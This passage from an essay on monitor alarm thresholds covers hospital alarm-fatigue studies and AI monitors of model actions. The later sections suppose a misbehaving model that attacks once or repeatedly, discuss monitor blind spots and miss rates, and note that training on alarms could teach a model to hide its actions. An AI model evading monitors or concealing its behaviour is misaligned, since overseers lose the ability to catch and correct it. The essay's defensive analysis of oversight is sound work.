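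Operators who can't tell whether the process has changed can correct part of each error. If they correct a fraction g, the variance of a stable process rises from σ² to 2σ²/(2 − g). Correcting a fifth of each error therefore raises the variance by only 11%. After a lasting shift, ten such corrections remove about 89% of the displacement, though some serious misses may occur in the meantime.

### Hospitals that removed alarms

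Hospitals have tried the opposite of lowering thresholds. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*, a team led by Deborah Whalen at Boston Medical Center changed the alarms for slow and fast heart rates on a 24-bed cardiac unit to "crisis" alarms, which nurses had to view and act on each time. The team removed alarms that reset themselves, and nurses adjusted settings to suit their patients.

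| Boston Medical Center | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audible alarms on the unit, per week | 87,823 | 9,967 |
| Heart-rate alarms among these | 62,793 | 3,970 |
| Noise on the unit | 90 decibels | 72 decibels |
| Alarms across medical and surgical units, per week | 1 million | 400,000 |

The first three rows come from Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital cuts alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* and the last from Fox News. On the pilot unit, the average fell from one alarm per bed every three minutes to one every 24 minutes. The reduction was 89% on that unit and 60% across the hospital.

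Staff filed no reports of adverse events involving cardiac monitoring during the pilot. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because such events may be rare and staff can report only the problems they notice.

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a Mayo Clinic team's attempt to cut one kind of oxygen alarm from 14 to 7 per patient-hour by changing the limits, adding delays and trying a new sensor. As a more direct safety check, the team also measured how long the babies' oxygen levels stayed within the target range, which could reveal harm even if nobody filed a report. A delay helps separate brief dips that correct themselves from more worrying ones that last, but it also postpones the response to a real emergency.

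Counting alarms before and after a change can mislead if the amount of monitoring also changes. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, hours of arterial pressure monitoring rose from 1,822 in the two months before the software arrived to 3,021 in the two months after. The researchers therefore compared alarms per hour of monitoring.

Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, found that new default settings and standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in a cardiac intensive care unit. In Boston's programme, nurses also had to respond to the alarms that remained, which may partly explain why it did better.

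In their review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) link alarm-management programmes with several components to fewer unnecessary alarms and safer monitoring. In another review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found that benefits varied and that there was little direct evidence about how well staff watch over patients or whether improvements last. They also warn against assuming that fewer alarms mean better surveillance. Their caution seems right, because hospitals can count the alarms they removed far more easily than the emergencies those alarms might have signalled.

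### When to lower the threshold anyway

The best argument for simply lowering the threshold is that it works immediately. A better detector can take months to build, and the next miss may be catastrophic. Extra review may also be a small burden compared with the harm from another miss.

In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 adds about 3,300 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 280 hours, or roughly $17,000 if a reviewer costs $60 an hour. An AI reviewer that cost ten cents an alarm would reduce that to about $330. A single action that destroyed a company's backups could cost far more than either amount, so an operator could reasonably lower the threshold to 1.5 or even further.

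The argument for lowering the threshold is strongest when one action can do irreversible harm. Anthropic relies partly on the idea that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once. Given many independent opportunities, even a model that attacked at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. If a model makes two attempts and the monitor's errors are independent, the monitor misses both about 5% of the time at a threshold of 2.27 and 0.4% of the time at 1.5. With a single attempt, the same change reduces the chance of a miss from 23% to 7%, a much larger gain. However, the monitor may have a blind spot for repeated attempts of the same kind, and then neither threshold would catch them.

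The lower threshold is the better choice only if several conditions hold. The monitor must have scored the missed case, and the score must have been close to the threshold. A person or another system must have time to examine the extra alarms, and false alarms must do little harm. The alarm must also arrive in time to help. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents checks actions after they happen, so a lower threshold there could limit the damage or prevent a repetition but couldn't stop the original action.

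Only some AI monitors meet these conditions. An offline monitor that passes its alarms to a second AI system can use a low threshold if the second system makes different errors and the operator tests the alarms it discards. A live check like Claude Code's can also use one, because a mistaken block does little harm. A low threshold is a poor fit for a monitor that sends alarms straight to a few busy people, or one that can suspend a user or alert the police. If the alarms are used to train a model, a lower threshold may also teach the model to hide what it does.

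Unlike NORAD, AI developers often have another quick option, which is to stop the activity. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By the end of August it had resumed both with stronger safeguards. Shutting down a product that customers use every day is much harder than pausing a test for a few weeks, so for such a product a lower threshold with an expiry date may be the best protection available on the day of the incident.
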